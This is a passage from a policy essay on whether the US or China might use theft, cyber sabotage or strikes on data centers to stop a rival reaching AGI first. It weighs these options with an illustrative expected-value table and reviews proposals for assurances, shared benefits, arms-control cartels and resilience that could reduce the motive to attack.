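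Strikes on data centers would be far harder to hide. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) drew wide attention to Stokes's discussion of them in September. The original CNAS report is milder than the headline. It proposes that officials run an exercise to work out when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI program. Stokes wants agencies to study the full range of measures, from diplomacy to preventive strikes, including which facilities the strikes would hit and how likely a general war would be. The report also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to convert it into wealth and power, and sometimes couldn't. If that is right, the case for risking war to stop a rival's AGI program is much weaker.

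Even a proposal to study strikes can quickly raise tension. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it the height of recklessness to strike data centers because of how China might use them in the future. According to a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of a Chinese state newspaper, warned that China would respond with missiles against the American mainland, not only in the Asia-Pacific. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but his prediction is plausible, since the United States would be attacking Chinese territory.

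States have already attacked data centers, although not to stop an AI project. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third commercial site in Bahrain was also hit, according to The Conversation's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*. The attacks were part of Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that one aim may have been to hurt Gulf states by damaging their reputation as a safe place to invest. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that the huge new AI sites will be high-value targets in future wars. The strikes show that cheap drones can reach large, undefended buildings, but they are little evidence of whether a state at peace would bomb a nuclear-armed rival over its AI research.

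A rough calculation shows why the milder options are so much more tempting. A government has reason to act if

(chance of a decisive loss) × (chance that acting prevents it) × (harm of that loss) > (added risk of general war) × (harm of general war)

The table uses invented figures for four responses. The last two columns show how likely a decisive loss must be before each response makes sense. The first of these is for leaders who think general war would be twice as bad as losing the race, and the second is for leaders who think it would be ten times as bad.

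| Response | Chance that it works | Added risk of war | Chance of loss needed, war twice as bad | War ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the model | 30% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Cyber sabotage | 20% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Strikes on data centers | 50% | 10% | 40% | No chance is high enough |
| General war | 80% | 100% | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

The calculation leaves out retaliation short of war, so it makes sabotage and strikes look somewhat better than they are. But the responses rank in the same order across a wide range of figures. Leaders who put the chance of a decisive loss at 20% would steal and might sabotage, but would not bomb. They would launch strikes only if they were fairly sure they were about to lose and were willing to accept a real risk of nuclear war. A slowly widening gap in output is unlikely to produce both conditions. General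 war, the only response that could stop a whole economy from growing, does not make sense in this example, however much leaders fear losing.

### Reducing the motive

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on AGI development into three strategies. A state can protect its facilities so that an attack is less likely to work, threaten to retaliate so that attacking would do its rival more harm, or reassure and reward the rival so that losing the race seems less terrible. In the example, halving the chance that strikes succeed raises the belief needed to justify them from 40% to 80%. Doubling the risk of war or halving the harm the rival expects from losing has the same effect.

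The strategies differ much more in how well they work despite the commitment problem, which arises because a state that wins the race may have no reason to keep its earlier promises.

Promises of restraint are the most likely to fail. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might persuade its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They identify two obstacles. First, a penalty that seems heavy today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far stronger. For example, a $1 trillion bond that the United States would forfeit for breaking its word equals about 3% of current American output, but would be only 0.3% if the economy were ten times as large. Second, intentions can change. A new president, or the same one after gaining overwhelming power, might want things that the government that made the promise did not.

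Fear of damaging its reputation is unlikely to be enough to stop the United States from breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. American voters might not punish a leader for doing so, especially if the country gained by it, and other countries can usually hold a state to account only if they will have power over it later. The same problem affects Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. A state would be most tempted to break that promise when it thought it was about to lose, which is when the other side would be relying on it.

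Assurances can still help, because real governments would be unsure of several things at once. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 50% chance that it would then use it against China's survival. The combined chance is 12.5%. In the table, that is enough to justify cyber sabotage for leaders who think war is only twice as bad as losing. If assurances halved the last of the three chances, the total would fall to about 6%, which is no longer enough. Patell and Guest add that a rival that expects to catch up needs to trust a promise only until it does. But they accept that reassurance would probably be insufficient if China were convinced that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead and intended to use it against China's survival.

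Assurances would be more reliable if the state giving them lost the ability to break them. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. The treaties that limited battleships followed the same logic, but AI is much easier to copy and change than a battleship. A company could build a model that refuses to help attack other countries, and the government could later retrain it or order another. Patell and Guest regard the stronger mechanisms as speculative, partly because some depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

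A promise to share the wealth that AGI creates has a similar problem, because the leader could break it once it had AGI. Sharing works better if the leader hands over something it can't take back. The leader could easily cut off access to a model over the internet, but a copy of the model, or chips in the rival's own data centers, would keep working. Transfers like these narrow the expected gap before it appears, so the rival doesn't need to trust the leader afterward. However, the leader would have to give up part of its lead, and American chip controls have instead restricted rivals' access to chips.

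In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a different kind of agreement, in which leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by using different hardware. They think ordinary arms control is poorly suited to AI because military and civilian systems often look identical and inspectors would have to examine a country's most valuable secrets. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to large markets. The cartel would reduce the fear that a commercial data center was hiding a weapons program. But it would do nothing about economic growth, and a state that had grown rich on civilian AI could leave the cartel and arm later.

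Protecting AI facilities depends less on trust. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, includes dispersing, hiding and hardening AI facilities and building spares, so that no single attack could cripple a country's AI. A rival can check these defenses against its own attack plans without having to believe the other side's stated intentions. But protection takes years to build, and a state that sees its rival moving data centers underground may conclude that it must strike before the work is finished. Gradual dispersal that begins well before anyone expects AGI would create much less pressure to strike early than a crash program would.

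Mazarr also proposes that the United States keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. If China did the same, neither country would have much reason to fear suddenly falling that far behind, but each would struggle to tell whether the other was trying to keep up or pull ahead. His plan works best if progress is as gradual as he expects, because each side then has time to see what the other is doing and match it.

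The state that expects to lose the race can also protect itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare to withstand advanced AI in a rival's hands, as well as to make its own AI industry more resilient. It also recommends developing ways to counter fast-changing military uses of AI and putting avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. A government confident that its nuclear forces, power grid and communications would survive has less to lose if its rival gets AGI first. This comes closer than the other proposals to avoiding the commitment problem, since the threatened state relies on its own preparations rather than its rival's promises. The strategy can't guarantee that state an equal share of future wealth or influence, but losing those is a much weaker reason to risk nuclear war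 than a threat to its survival.
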